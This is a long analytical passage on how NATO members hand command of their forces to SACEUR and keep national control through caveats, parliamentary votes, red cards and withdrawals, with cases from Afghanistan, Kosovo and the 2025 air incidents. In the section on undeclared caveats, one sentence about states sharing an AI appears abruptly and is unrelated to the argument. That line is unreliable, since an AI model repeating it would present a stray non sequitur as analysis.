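The full activation procedure would be too slow if a foreign bomber crossed a member's border. Members have therefore given SACEUR some authority before any crisis, mainly over ships and aircraft already on duty.

NATO keeps four standing naval groups, two of frigates and destroyers and two of minehunters, under its maritime command at Northwood. Members take turns supplying the ships. A frigate that joins a group normally serves for several months under NATO control, so the maritime commander can send it to a new patrol area without asking members to offer forces again. Its government can still object to a task or call the ship home.

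NATO commanders have to make faster decisions in peacetime air defence. Members keep fighters ready to take off within minutes, and those with enough aircraft also guard the airspace of allies that have few or none, as they have for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania since 2004. Without waiting for the Council to meet, allied air operations centres under the air command at Ramstein can order the fighters to take off, identify an unknown aircraft and escort it away. Governments keep some of the hardest decisions for themselves, including whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner.

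SACEUR has less authority over land forces that wait at home. From 2004, for example, he had "preparation control" over units on rotation in the NATO Response Force, a pool of high-readiness units that NATO used until 2024. According to the 2011 edition of NATO's doctrine, this let him set training objectives, oversee readiness and have the units certified, but not send them on an operation. For that, governments still had to transfer authority, which they were supposed to do before deployment began.

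The preparation shortened the procedure considerably in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and NATO activated its defence plans the same day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Activates Response Force; Austin Calls on Allies to Increase Contributions* reported that NATO had activated about a third of the response force, including some 7,000 American troops. Lopez (2022) reported in *With activation of NATO Response Force, US military ready to provide forces* that the Alliance had never before used these forces for deterrence and defence, and that the Pentagon was ready to provide forces if NATO asked. Activating the plans had therefore not transferred every American unit that NATO might want.

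The comparison with Kosovo makes the newer arrangement look slightly better than it is. In 2022, members were sending troops to protect allies who wanted them there, whereas in 1998 they were considering an attack on a state that had not attacked any of them. They would probably have hesitated in 1998 even with a force on permanent alert.

The Allied Reaction Force replaced the response force in July 2024. It is part of the NATO Force Model, under which members agreed in 2022 to have well over 100,000 troops ready within ten days and about 200,000 more within thirty. Under the 2025 doctrine, the model also assigns particular forces to the defence of particular members in advance. A Lithuanian planner can know which foreign brigade should arrive, study its equipment and rehearse with it. But readiness and assignment do not transfer authority over the brigade, and its government still has to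 release it.

In 2015, defence ministers authorised SACEUR to alert high-readiness troops, prepare them and move them to their departure points while the Council decides whether to deploy them. The 2011 doctrine also allows a standing defence plan to set the conditions under which SACEUR starts activating forces without a new directive. Members agree such a plan before a crisis, so they can have part of the argument calmly, but they may have trouble foreseeing the crisis in which it will apply.

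### Drones over Poland and jets over Estonia

The air incidents of September 2025 tested the standing authority for air defence. On the night of 9 September, around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, with help from an Italian surveillance aircraft. The Council discussed the incident the next day, after the shooting was over.

On 12 September, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an effort to strengthen air defence along its eastern border. Denmark, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the first to offer extra forces. SACEUR could direct the aircraft he already had, but he again depended on nations to offer more.

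Lauterbach (2026), in *The Europeanization of NATO*, treated the Polish incident as a shift from American-led to European-enabled defence and argued that Europe's air forces had shown they could take the lead in Europe. European crews did most of the visible work that night, but within an air defence system commanded by an American SACEUR, who also launched Eastern Sentry. The incident is better evidence that transferring authority in advance allows a quick response than that Europeans have taken over leadership.

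A harder case followed on 19 September, when three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace. Italian F-35s on air policing duty intercepted them but did not fire. After the Council met on 23 September, Secretary General Mark Rutte said decisions on whether to fire are made in real time, using available intelligence about the threat. NATO had assessed that these aircraft posed no immediate threat.

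Nobody had to wait for the Council in either incident, so the procedure was fast enough. But the incidents did not settle how much a commander may do on his own authority against a crewed aircraft. Shooting down a MiG-31, unlike shooting down a drone, could kill two Russian officers and draw all the members into a war their governments had not discussed. A government that places fighters under NATO control in peacetime accepts some of that risk, and the limits it sets on opening fire matter more than the degree of command it transfers.

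### SACEUR's two jobs

SACEUR also commands US forces in Europe, which gives him a second set of powers. He answers to NATO for Allied operations and to the US President, through the defence secretary, for US forces.

When the United States transfers a brigade to NATO, the same general can command it as an American officer before the transfer and as SACEUR afterwards. He cannot transfer it on his own initiative, because the US government decides whether to do so and on what terms.

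The double post lets American forces move before NATO is ready. In early February 2022, three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent troops to Poland and Romania under American command. Of the other members, only the two host countries had to agree. The officer directing the deployment also knew NATO's plans, which made it easier to coordinate the two.

It can also leave allies unsure who is doing what. During the 1999 air campaign, General Wesley Clark held both posts. The United States kept its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles under national control and planned their missions separately from NATO's. Clark could see both plans but his Allied subordinates could not, so Allied officers controlling the same airspace did not always know when American aircraft would appear.

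The United States sits on the Council and can block any directive it dislikes, which makes an open conflict between the two jobs less likely. The danger is greater once the Council has agreed to a plan, because Washington could then refuse to release American forces that the plan relies on. The general would still have to carry out the plan as SACEUR, while withholding the troops he needed for it as an American commander.

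### Europeans take the joint force commands

In February 2026, NATO members agreed to redistribute the senior posts below SACEUR. European officers would lead all three joint force commands, at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, and Americans would lead the air, land and maritime commands. Americans had previously led Naples and Norfolk, and a British admiral had led the maritime command.

On 24 September 2026, General Nick Perry became the first British officer to lead Joint Force Command Norfolk, according to NATO (2026). He succeeded Vice Admiral Doug Perry of the US Navy, who had held the post since January 2024. NATO linked the appointment to its decision to strengthen European leadership across the command structure.

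There is a good case that this moves real authority. Under NATO's deployment doctrine, a joint force command first plans the operation under SHAPE's direction and carries the responsibilities of the joint task force headquarters until that headquarters exists. The task force commander then normally receives operational control of all the NATO forces in the area. He decides the order in which they arrive, sets priorities for movement and approves the deployment plans of the land, air and maritime commanders under him. A European in this job can assign missions to an American division that Washington has transferred.

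The posts do not guarantee him the job. Under the 2011 doctrine, SACEUR proposes a commander for each operation, the Military Committee endorses the choice and the Council receives it. Under the deployment doctrine, SACEUR simply appoints the task force commander. Either way, an American officer has a large say in which European takes command, although it would be awkward to pass over the general who has spent two years planning for the region.

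The counterargument is that a commander can use only what governments have transferred to him. American forces supply much of the Alliance's satellite intelligence, long-range transport, aerial refuelling and precision strike. Transferring an infantry battalion does not transfer the aircraft that carries it or the satellite that finds the enemy. Nations remain responsible for moving their own forces, and NATO coordinates the movements. A European commander might give a German brigade top priority and then have to wait for American transport aircraft that Washington needed elsewhere.

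Lieutenant-General Charles Bouchard, a Canadian officer, commanded NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya. European aircraft flew most of the strikes, but the United States supplied most of the refuelling and surveillance, and some European air forces ran short of munitions. Bouchard had real authority over the aircraft assigned to him, but the campaign could not have continued in the same form if the United States had withdrawn its tankers.

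The new division of posts also keeps Americans involved in decisions about those assets. NATO's 2025 doctrine allows SACEUR to name one commander as "supported" and others of equal rank as "supporting". If a European joint force commander were the supported one, he would direct the general effort and could request help from the American air commander. He would have a strong claim on the aircraft, but if the two disagreed about how many he should get, SACEUR, who is also an American, would decide.

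In a large war against Russia, control of intelligence, transport and strike forces would probably matter more than the nationality of the joint force commander. Nationality would matter more in a smaller operation that European members can supply themselves, because the commander would then have authority over most of what the operation needs. The posts may also become more valuable over time. European officers who have written the regional plans and run the headquarters would be better placed to keep an operation going if the United States withheld its forces, provided their governments had bought tankers and satellites to replace the American ones.

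## Setting national conditions on use

Before a government can transfer a force to SACEUR, it has to settle who may send the troops abroad and what an Allied commander may do with them. In the United States the President can send them, while in Germany parliament normally has to agree first. To win enough support for sending a force, governments often accept restrictions on its use, so a rule that puzzles a commander may have come from a bargain between two political parties at home.

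### The United States: the President keeps command

President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25, on peace operations, on 3 May 1994, seven months after eighteen American soldiers died in a raid in Mogadishu, Somalia. Many in Congress blamed the United Nations, although American officers had commanded the raid. According to the White House's public summary, *PDD-25* (1994), the President "will never relinquish command authority over U.S. forces" but may place them under a foreign commander's operational control case by case.

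Under the summary's definition, a UN commander with operational control can give tasks to American units that the President has already deployed. The commander cannot change their mission, send them outside the agreed area, split them up, divide their supplies, reorganise them, or discipline or promote anyone. This authority is close to NATO's OPCON and narrower than the operational control Washington usually gives its own generals.

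Before recommending that troops take part, American officials must also consider whether the operation needs American participation to succeed, whether they can identify an end point, whether Congress and the public will support it, and whether the command arrangements are acceptable. If combat is likely, they must also consider whether the government is determined to commit enough forces and has a plan to win. The larger the American role, the less likely the United States is to accept a UN commander. For large combat missions, it prefers command by the United States or by a competent regional organisation such as NATO.

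American officers serving under a UN commander can still report separately to their own superiors, and can refer to them any order that is illegal or outside the agreed mission. The White House said this arrangement was not intended to undermine the UN chain of command.

Congress has a smaller part in the decision than most European parliaments do. The Clinton administration promised to consult congressional leaders and tell them about command arrangements, but it did not promise to ask their permission. Congress can try to end an operation once it has begun, under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Mello (2019), in *National restrictions in multinational military operations*, argued that such a power is much weaker than a vote beforehand, because legislators are reluctant to accept the consequences of reversing a commitment their country has already made.

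In 2015, President Barack Obama issued a memorandum with new guidance on UN operations. It described PDD-25 as the last formal presidential guidance on the subject and cited the growth of UN missions since then (White House, 2015). The 1994 summary traced the rule on command to the Constitution and federal law, so the rule's basis is older than either document. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine for multinational operations repeats the rule.

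### Germany: parliament votes first

In 1993, the German government approved military deployments in Bosnia and Somalia on its own authority. The Free Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, and the opposition Social Democrats challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court ruled against them on the main point, holding in its *Judgment of 12 July 1994* that German forces could take part in NATO operations that implemented UN Security Council decisions. But it also held that the government must obtain approval for armed operations from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, generally beforehand. According to the extract in German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*, approval may come later only in exceptional emergencies.

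Some critics thought the Court had still left parliament too little say. IALANA, a lawyers' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, objected in *Die Rechtsprechung des BVerfG z ParlBetG* (2015) that the judges had accepted NATO's wider geographical role without requiring a new law. In its view, this spared the government a public debate about the Alliance's purpose.

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 set out a procedure for applying the judgment. The government sends the Bundestag a motion that states the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, capabilities, duration and cost. Members can accept or reject the motion but cannot amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. No government has lost a vote on a deployment, although Chancellor Gerhard Schröder came close in 2001 and won only by tying the deployment to a vote of confidence.

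German legislators influence a mandate before it reaches them for a vote. Saideman and Auerswald interviewed German officials and legislators for *Comparing Caveats* (2012), who described how ministries sounded out key committee members and then wrote a mandate that would attract broad support. The mandates for Afghanistan had to be renewed every year. They capped the number of troops, largely confined them to the north and sometimes covered a single type of aircraft. A NATO planner who wanted more from Germany therefore had to persuade legislators who might not vote on the subject for months.

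The Act lets the government proceed alone when danger is imminent, provided it seeks approval as soon as possible. In 2015, the Court ruled on an evacuation by military aircraft from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote. It held that the government did not have to seek approval for a completed operation, but did have to inform members of the Bundestag. The World Socialist Web Site's *German court clears the way for military deployments without parliamentary approval* (2015), a hostile account, presented this as a further weakening of parliament. The exception shifts power to the government only for operations short enough to finish before a vote, so it would not cover a long deployment under a NATO commander.

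The requirement for a Bundestag mandate applies to armed operations, which the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) took to include some flights by German crew on unarmed NATO surveillance aircraft. Soldiers can be stationed abroad without a mandate, as in the brigade Germany is building up in Lithuania. If the brigade had to fight, SACEUR would urgently need an answer, but the government would probably have to obtain a vote or rely on the emergency rule.

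### Sweden and Finland: from neutrality to an alliance

Sweden and Finland wrote their deployment rules as countries outside any alliance. In Mello's survey, which predates their joining NATO, both parliaments could veto a deployment beforehand. Finland also required a UN mandate, and Sweden ruled out offensive operations. International law does not require a UN mandate for collective self-defence, but the old rule would have made it difficult for Finland to join a NATO operation that lacked one, such as the one over Kosovo.

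Sweden joined NATO in March 2024. Its constitution lets the government send armed forces abroad to fulfil an international obligation that the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, has approved. Otherwise the government needs a law that permits the deployment or the Riksdag's consent in the particular case. The Riksdag has approved the North Atlantic Treaty, but Article 5 does not require any member to send troops, so a government relying on the treaty would have to argue that it was obliged to send them in that case. The government avoided that argument for its first large NATO land deployment by getting the Riksdag's approval in late 2024. A reduced battalion arrived in Latvia in early 2025.

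### What caveats restrict

Parliamentary approval determines whether a force can deploy abroad. Caveats restrict what the force does once deployed, and a government can impose them whether or not its parliament has voted. Auerswald and Saideman describe several forms of caveat in *NATO at War* (2014), and their earlier article and Mello provide other examples.

| What the caveat restricts | Example |
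|---|---|
| Place | German troops in Afghanistan could not leave the north unless their defence minister agreed |
| Task | Norway ruled out ground attacks by its F-16s in the 1999 Kosovo campaign |
| Conditions | Some contingents in Afghanistan could not operate at night or in snow |
| Partners | Some contingents could not work alongside certain others |
| Size of unit | Some governments did not let commanders break up a battalion or brigade into smaller groups |
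| Consultation | French mentors needed permission from Paris to leave their area with the Afghan troops they were training |

The restriction on splitting units adds little under OPCON, but a nation that transfers OPCOM can use it to keep its force together.

A government can get the same result as a written caveat by choosing what to send. In 1999, the Clinton administration sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but delayed their support units, including the ground spotters who would find targets. The helicopters never fought in Kosovo, although NATO commanders had badly wanted them.

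### Caveats and rules of engagement

Rules of engagement state when troops may use their weapons and how much force they may use. For a NATO operation, military commanders request a set of rules from an agreed catalogue and the North Atlantic Council approves them. The rules apply to every contingent, but a nation can hold its own troops to tighter ones if its law or policy requires it. Troops also keep their right of self-defence, which national laws define differently.

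Suppose the common rules allow soldiers to fire on a group preparing an ambush. A nation might forbid its troops to fire until the ambush begins, which changes the rule for them alone. Or it might leave the rule unchanged but forbid them to enter the district where ambushes happen. In *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018), Fermann and Frost-Nielsen proposed measuring direct restrictions on the use of force against the coalition's rules of engagement, and treating limits on tasks and movement as indirect restrictions. They wrote the paper partly because researchers had used the word "caveat" inconsistently, which made findings hard to compare.

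Germany did both in Afghanistan. It kept its troops in the north and attached "Special Remarks" to NATO's rules of engagement that prohibited lethal force except against an attack in progress or about to start. Saideman and Auerswald reported that, in practice, German soldiers could not fire on attackers who had begun to move away, even if only to reach a better position. The remarks also appeared to rule out raids on bomb factories or Taliban leaders.

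### Declared, undeclared and "soft" caveats

Governments normally give NATO their official restrictions in writing and inform the other contingents. The commander's staff can then plan around these restrictions, for example by assigning a garrison task to a contingent that cannot leave its sector and keeping a more flexible one in reserve.

Undeclared caveats are harder to manage because the commander may discover them only by giving an order. Saideman and Auerswald cited the violence in Mitrovica after Kosovo declared independence in 2008, which may have revealed restrictions that some contributors to NATO's Kosovo force had never stated. In November 2005, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from member countries, called for fewer caveats. Mello writes that it particularly emphasized ending undeclared ones, so that planners could take restrictions into account. States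 that shared an AI would have the same reason to declare their conditions before anyone used it.

Officers also described "soft caveats", which a deployed unit imposes on itself because it expects trouble at home. A battalion commander may cancel a risky patrol the week before a parliamentary debate without any instruction from the capital. A government cannot declare such a restriction to NATO because it may not know about it.

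A nation writes a caveat for a situation it expects, while its officer uses a "red card" to stop a particular order, often one that nobody foresaw. Consultation requirements fall between the two, because the commander knows in advance that a call home will be necessary but not how long it will take or what the answer will be.

### Afghanistan, 2003 to 2009

NATO took over the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in August 2003, when it operated mainly around Kabul. As the force spread across Afghanistan in 2005 and 2006, governments that had volunteered for peacekeeping found their troops in a war. Senior officers at SHAPE estimated that there were between 50 and 80 known national restrictions, or caveats. Fermann (2019), in *Coping with Caveats in Coalition Warfare*, mentions an eighty-page document in which NATO generals described 70 of them. These totals are a poor measure of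 the problem because they leave out undeclared restrictions and count a ban on leaving the north the same as a minor limit on one piece of equipment.

Saideman and Auerswald wanted to know why some governments restricted their troops more than others. They conducted about 85 interviews with officials and officers, including former ISAF commanders, and compared Canada, France and Germany in detail. They also rated the caveats of 16 countries that had sent about 500 troops or more, looking mainly at limits on movement and on offensive operations.

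They expected coalition governments to impose tighter caveats. A party that dislikes a deployment can demand conditions in return for its support, and all the parties must then agree to any change. A president, or a prime minister with a single-party majority, can decide with less bargaining, so the outcome depends more on that leader or on the officer who is delegated the decision.

| Type of government | Tight caveats | Medium | Loose | Medium, later loose |
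|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for at least part of the period, in the authors' grouping | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark | None |
| Presidential or mostly single-party | Romania, Spain | Australia | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Canada, France |

Seven of the eight countries classed as coalitions had significant caveats, but Turkey's place in that group is doubtful because its coalition ended in 2002, before NATO took over ISAF. If Turkey is counted with the other governments, three of seven coalitions had tight caveats, against three of nine other governments. The difference is then mainly in how many had loose caveats: only one of the coalitions, Denmark, against five of the other governments. Sixteen countries are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, particularly as the ratings relied on interviews and press accounts of rules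 that many governments kept secret.

Differences in threat and public support do not fully explain which countries had loose caveats. Islamist bombers killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004, yet Spain's contingent had tight caveats, while Poland, which had suffered no comparable attack, had loose ones. Public support for the mission averaged 21 per cent in Poland and 38 per cent in Germany. Public opinion may still have some influence, since a government may restrict its troops to stop an unpopular war from becoming a political issue, but on this comparison it is a poor predictor of which governments will do so.

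### Canada, France and Germany

Canada began with tight restrictions. In 2002, its commanders needed advance approval for any mission that risked harm to civilians or their property, which in practice meant calling home whenever the battle group left base. In early 2004, Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, the Canadian who led the NATO effort in Kabul, sometimes waited a day or longer for an answer. A few times he had to look for an alternative to Canadian troops. Lieutenant General Rick Hillier, a Canadian who commanded all of ISAF, nicknamed the Canadian battalion (CANBAT) "CAN'T BAT" and had to ask Ottawa to overrule the Canadian colonel in charge of the contingent.

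Canada eased the restrictions in 2005, when Hillier became its chief of the defence staff. His predecessor, Ray Henault, had concentrated on preventing misconduct because Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death in Somalia in 1993. Hillier had seen tight restrictions hamper troops in the Balkans and wanted commanders to be able to act first and explain later. Brigadier General David Fraser, who led Canadian troops in heavy fighting in 2006, told Saideman and Auerswald that he had to notify Ottawa of operations but did not need its approval.

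France loosened its restrictions after a change of president. Jacques Chirac kept most French troops in Kabul, although a small special forces contingent fought in the south with little publicity. After Nicolas Sarkozy took office in 2007, France sent a battalion to the more dangerous province of Kapisa and let its mentors travel with Afghan units. Sarkozy wanted more influence in NATO and believed France had to contribute more to get it.

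Germany changed less, even under a new governing coalition. In April 2009, Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung lifted some restrictions on offensive operations and heavy weapons after fighting increased in the north. Members of the parliamentary defence committee were surprised to learn of this in July. The mandate fixed where German troops could serve and how many could go, but the minister could change how they fought.

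The Canadian and French cases are good evidence that one person can remove caveats quickly, but weaker evidence for Saideman and Auerswald's explanation of why that person did it. They used interviews with leaders and their colleagues to sort the leaders into those who cared more about results and those who cared more about their troops' conduct, but they already knew which leaders had loosened the rules. Their theory is also consistent with either outcome in a presidential system. Auerswald and Saideman (2014) again found a difference between coalition governments and presidential or single-party ones in their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, which draws on more than 250 interviews.

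### How caveats affected operations

In spring 2006, rioters attacked a Norwegian reconstruction team at Meymana, in northern Afghanistan. According to Auerswald and Saideman, the Norwegians were outgunned, and ISAF could not send nearby forces, most importantly the Germans, because their caveats kept them in their own areas. British troops moving into the far south eventually sent a relief force. German officials later maintained that NATO had never asked their troops to help an ally, and that the minister could have agreed if it had. Allied officers disputed this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander who expects a refusal may not spend time asking.

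Caveats also disrupted the training of the Afghan army. NATO placed teams of 30 to 40 mentors with Afghan battalions to help them plan and call in artillery and aircraft. When a battalion with German mentors moved out of the north, the mentors stayed behind, so the battalion lost that help as it went somewhere more dangerous. French mentors could move with their battalion after a call to Paris. Canadian officers reported that after a mass prison break in 2008, one French team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late, which affected an important operation.

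The fighting fell unevenly on national contingents. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers and had a contingent of about 2,830, while Germany had lost 29 and had about 4,245. The difference helps to explain the resentment, but it is not a measure of the caveats' effect, because Canada held Kandahar, one of the most violent provinces, and Germany held the quieter north.

Nobody has measured how much caveats reduced ISAF's chances of success. The evidence is mostly incidents and testimony from officers, many of them from countries with loose rules and some reason to complain. It is convincing that caveats caused delays and reduced flexibility, but it does not establish that ISAF would have succeeded without them, given the other obstacles it faced.

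### Whether caveats are the price of participation

General John Craddock, who was SACEUR from 2006 to 2009, said that caveats put every service member in Afghanistan at greater risk and damaged unity of command. A commander who nominally has 40,000 troops may have only a fraction available to answer a call for help, and the contingents with the fewest caveats then repeatedly take on the most dangerous work. Saideman and Auerswald linked the combination of caveats and troop shortages to the United States' decision to nearly double its force in 2009.

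The reply is that many of these troops would not have come on any other terms. Mello gives the example of Kosovo in 1999, when Germany and Norway joined an air campaign that had no UN authorisation. German Tornados carried missiles to suppress Serbian air defences but did not bomb other targets. If NATO had demanded that they do everything American aircraft did, it might have lost their help, and someone else would have had to suppress those defences.

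The 2011 air campaign over Libya offers similar evidence. Saideman (2011), in *Flying While Thinking about No Fly Zone*, quoted a press report that Britain, France, Norway, Denmark and Canada were striking ground targets while the Netherlands and Sweden patrolled the no-fly zone or flew reconnaissance. Saideman (2009) had thought disputes over caveats made NATO unlikely to agree soon on another operation outside its own area. NATO agreed to one within eighteen months, and governments that did not want to bomb could take part in other ways.

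In 2017 the political scientist Per Marius Frost-Nielsen compared the Danish, Dutch and Norwegian contributions to that campaign. He tested three explanations for caveats: bargaining between parties at home, a wish to satisfy allies, and leaders' fear of risk. In Mello's summary, each explanation fitted at least one country. Frost-Nielsen concluded that domestic politics helped explain whether a government imposed caveats, and outside pressure which kind it chose. If he is right, allies who press a reluctant government are more likely to get a more useful caveat than to prevent caveats altogether.

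Parliaments may be less responsible for caveats than NATO officials have claimed. In 2004, Secretary General Jaap de Hoop Scheffer attributed many caveats to "heavy parliamentary procedures". But Danish troops in Afghanistan had loose caveats, even though Denmark's parliament has to approve deployments and its governments are usually coalitions. In Canada, senior officers set the early restrictions, and parliament played almost no part.

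The Canadian case also limits the defence of caveats. Canada relaxed its rules in 2005 and stayed, so its participation had not depended on them. Germany's restriction of its troops to the north is easier to defend, because the government needed a new vote every year and a broader mandate might have lost support. Undeclared caveats are the hardest to justify. They may spare a government an awkward conversation with its allies, but they lead the commander to plan around troops who will be unavailable.

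All this evidence comes from operations that members could decline to join. Governments defending a member's territory would have more at stake and might impose fewer restrictions. But a restriction that kept a contingent in its sector would also do more harm, because an attacker could go around it. The comparison of threat and caveats in Afghanistan gives little reason to assume that danger alone would make governments relax their rules.

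## Refusing an order and taking forces back

Full command also lets a government refuse a particular order for its own troops or bring them home, whatever caveats it declared beforehand. The best-known refusal in NATO's history came in June 1999, days after the bombing of Yugoslavia stopped, when a British general would not carry out an order from SACEUR.

### The race to Pristina airfield

As Serbian forces left Kosovo, NATO's Kosovo Force (KFOR) waited across the border in Macedonia. Its commander, Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, worked from a run-down shoe factory outside Skopje (Gareth, 2026, *Pristina*). He reported to Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command. Ellis reported to General Wesley Clark, who was both SACEUR and commander of US forces in Europe.

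Russia wanted a part in the peacekeeping, but the two sides had not agreed what it would be. On 11 June, about 200 Russian soldiers left their peacekeeping posts in Bosnia and drove towards the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital. If they held the runway, Russia could fly in more troops.

Clark wanted NATO to reach the airfield first. According to *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (Fox, 1999), Clark ordered British and French airborne troops to seize it by helicopter. The British paratroopers were standing by, but the operation never took place. Jackson told Clark that the French, the Americans and finally the British were refusing to let their troops take part. KFOR's main advance had also slipped by 24 hours because several contingents, particularly the American one, were not ready.

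The Russians reached the airfield hours before NATO troops entered the province. When Jackson arrived on the evening of 12 June, the Russians would not let him into the terminal, and he briefed the press on the runway.

### The order to block the runways

In *Retired General Wesley Clark's "Waging Modern War"*, a PBS interview about his memoir, Clark said he was with Jackson at about 8:30 a.m. on Sunday 13 June.

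1. Clark ordered Jackson to block the runways, and Jackson refused.
2. Clark suggested calling General Sir Charles Guthrie, Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff and Jackson's superior in the national chain of command. Guthrie spoke to Jackson, then told Clark that he agreed with Jackson. He added that General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, did too.
3. Clark was surprised, because he understood that Washington had itself suggested blocking the runways. He called Shelton, for whom it was about three in the morning.
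4. Shelton said he and Guthrie had agreed that they did not want a confrontation, but that he supported Clark. Clark replied that Shelton had "a policy problem".

The writer Graham King quotes a sharper exchange from the memoir. Jackson asked on whose authority Clark was giving the order. Clark answered that he had the authority as SACEUR and had the Secretary General's backing. Jackson said, "Sir, I'm not starting World War Three for you." Clark replied that he only wanted to block the runways, to avoid a crisis later.

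Jackson gave the same reason for refusing in a recorded interview summarised by Legasee, a British archive of veterans' testimony. Fox's account, which draws on a member of Jackson's staff, gives the contributing nations a larger role. It says Jackson made clear to Clark that the national commanders were refusing the order, but did not exactly refuse it himself.

The sources disagree about when Jackson made the remark. Fox places it in a teleconference on 11 June, Clark's interview points to 13 June, and a British newspaper report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1999) places it on 24 June, when Clark came to complain that Jackson had not followed his orders. Clark's date is the most convincing because he tied the refusal to a particular sequence of calls. Fox probably treated two orders as one: the order to seize the airfield before the Russians came and the order to block it afterwards.

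Clark also tried to use American helicopters. The Irish Times' *When Generals Differ* reported that he asked Ellis to block the runway. According to Fox, Ellis, an American admiral, referred SACEUR's order to his own government, as Jackson had done. Shelton and Guthrie then decided not to endorse Clark's plan. Another press account, relayed by the World Socialist Web Site, says Jackson declined to use British armour after political leaders in London balked at moving tanks so close to the Russians.

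The runways stayed open, and British troops surrounded the airfield. The singer James Blunt, then a captain at the head of the column, recalled in *How James Blunt saved us from World War 3* that the order over the radio was to "destroy" the Russians. Clark described a much more limited order, and Blunt's account is weak evidence of what Clark said because the order reached him through several headquarters. Blunt also recalled that the Russians ran short of food and water after a couple of days and asked to share the airfield.

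Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had meanwhile refused to let Russian transport aircraft fly over them. On 18 June, Russia and the United States agreed that Russian troops would serve in the American, French and German sectors of Kosovo, without a sector of their own. Jackson's refusal did NATO little harm, but that does not prove his judgement was right, because the reinforcements Clark feared had no easy way to arrive.

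### Full command and British numbers

Britain's formal power of full command over its own troops decided the dispute. Fox pointed out that Jackson had only operational control. In Fox's view, moving against the Russians, as Clark had ordered, was a different mission from the one the Council had endorsed, and each government could refuse the order for its own contingent.

But Jackson was also an Allied officer under SACEUR, and a national right of refusal did not obviously cover his decision as KFOR's commander to reject the order. Guthrie's support made the refusal Britain's decision, which removed the problem. If Guthrie had sided with Clark, Jackson would have had to obey or resign. Clark himself had suggested the call, and he told PBS that commanders cannot act in war without the support of governments.

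Britain's informal power came from the number of soldiers it sent. It supplied most of the troops in the first advance, held the sector around Pristina and had a British general in charge. Clark called it "essentially a British operation under my command". He thought the United States had lost influence by avoiding the leading role on the ground, and recalled that Eisenhower had been supreme commander in the Second World War because Americans supplied most of the troops.

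Guthrie's conversation with Shelton also mattered, because Britain could keep its own soldiers out but could not have stopped Washington from sending American helicopters. Shelton's position is hard to establish. Fox says Shelton backed Jackson, Clark says Shelton told him the opposite, and The Independent cited a *Newsweek* report that Clark and Jackson both sought political backing and only Jackson received it. Whatever Shelton said, Washington neither pressed London to change its mind nor sent its own forces instead.

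Shelton later told a Senate committee that he found Jackson's actions "troubling". The committee's chairman, John Warner, said the United States might have to insist that Americans fill all the key posts in NATO's chain of command. That would not have helped Clark much, because the British troops would still have answered to London even if an American in Jackson's place had passed the order on.

### Red cards in an air operations centre

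Fox counted at least three such refusals, known as red cards, during the move into Kosovo, and reported that contingents kept using them freely afterwards, the Americans most of all.

In an air campaign, the red card is part of the daily routine. Planners in an air operations centre assign aircraft to targets in an air tasking order, which usually covers one day's flying. Each contributing nation can keep an officer in the centre, often with a legal adviser, to check the targets proposed for its aircraft. This officer, the red card holder, approves a target, refuses it or calls home for a decision.

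Suppose the planners assign Dutch aircraft to strike a bridge that civilians still use, and the Dutch officer refuses. The planners can assign the strike to another nation's aircraft, choose a different weapon or time, or drop the target. The refusal binds only Dutch aircraft, so it keeps the Dutch government from being responsible for the strike but may not spare the bridge. If only the Dutch have the right aircraft that day, the refusal also spares the bridge.

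The system works best for targets that planners choose days ahead. When a missile launcher appears that may move within minutes, the officer has to decide alone or risk losing the target while waiting for an answer from home. Governments therefore have to choose an officer whose judgement they trust and give that officer clear instructions.

Governments seldom publish refusals made inside an operations centre, but Clark described a similar national veto over targets in the 1999 air campaign. He told PBS that he asked the Pentagon early on to release more targets, and that five or six days into the war it was rejecting his requests because the targets did not fit its categories. These refusals came from Washington, not from an officer sitting beside the planners. Although Clark was American and held both the NATO and US posts in Europe, he could not always use American aircraft as he wished.

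### How a transfer ends

A government that objects to a whole operation, or needs its troops elsewhere, can take the force back. But most transfers end when the agreed period runs out, another unit takes over or the operation closes. NATO's 2025 doctrine treats termination and redeployment as planned stages of an operation. The nation and SACEUR have to agree when authority passes back, as they did for the original transfer, because someone must be responsible for protecting a convoy on its way to the port and deciding which units leave first.

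The North Atlantic Treaty requires a member to give a year's notice before leaving the Alliance. The notice for leaving an operation depends instead on what the government agreed when it transferred the force and on what it thinks it owes its allies. If it orders its troops home immediately, they will go, and its allies can object but not stop them.

In 2009 Spain decided to withdraw its troops from KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo. On 19 March, Defence Minister Carme Chacón told Spanish soldiers there that they would be home by the end of the summer. Spain had about 620 troops in the force and had not recognised Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence. Allies complained that they had received almost no warning, and the US State Department said it was deeply disappointed. The Spanish government promised to coordinate the timetable with its allies but did not reverse the decision, and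 the contingent left that year.

The practical harm to KFOR was probably small. Spain supplied roughly 4 per cent of the force, and in June NATO defence ministers agreed to shrink the whole force to about 10,000. If Spain had waited a few months, it could have left as part of a common reduction. The greater harm was to the other governments' confidence that nobody would leave early, which matters because each contingent relies on its neighbours to hold their sectors.

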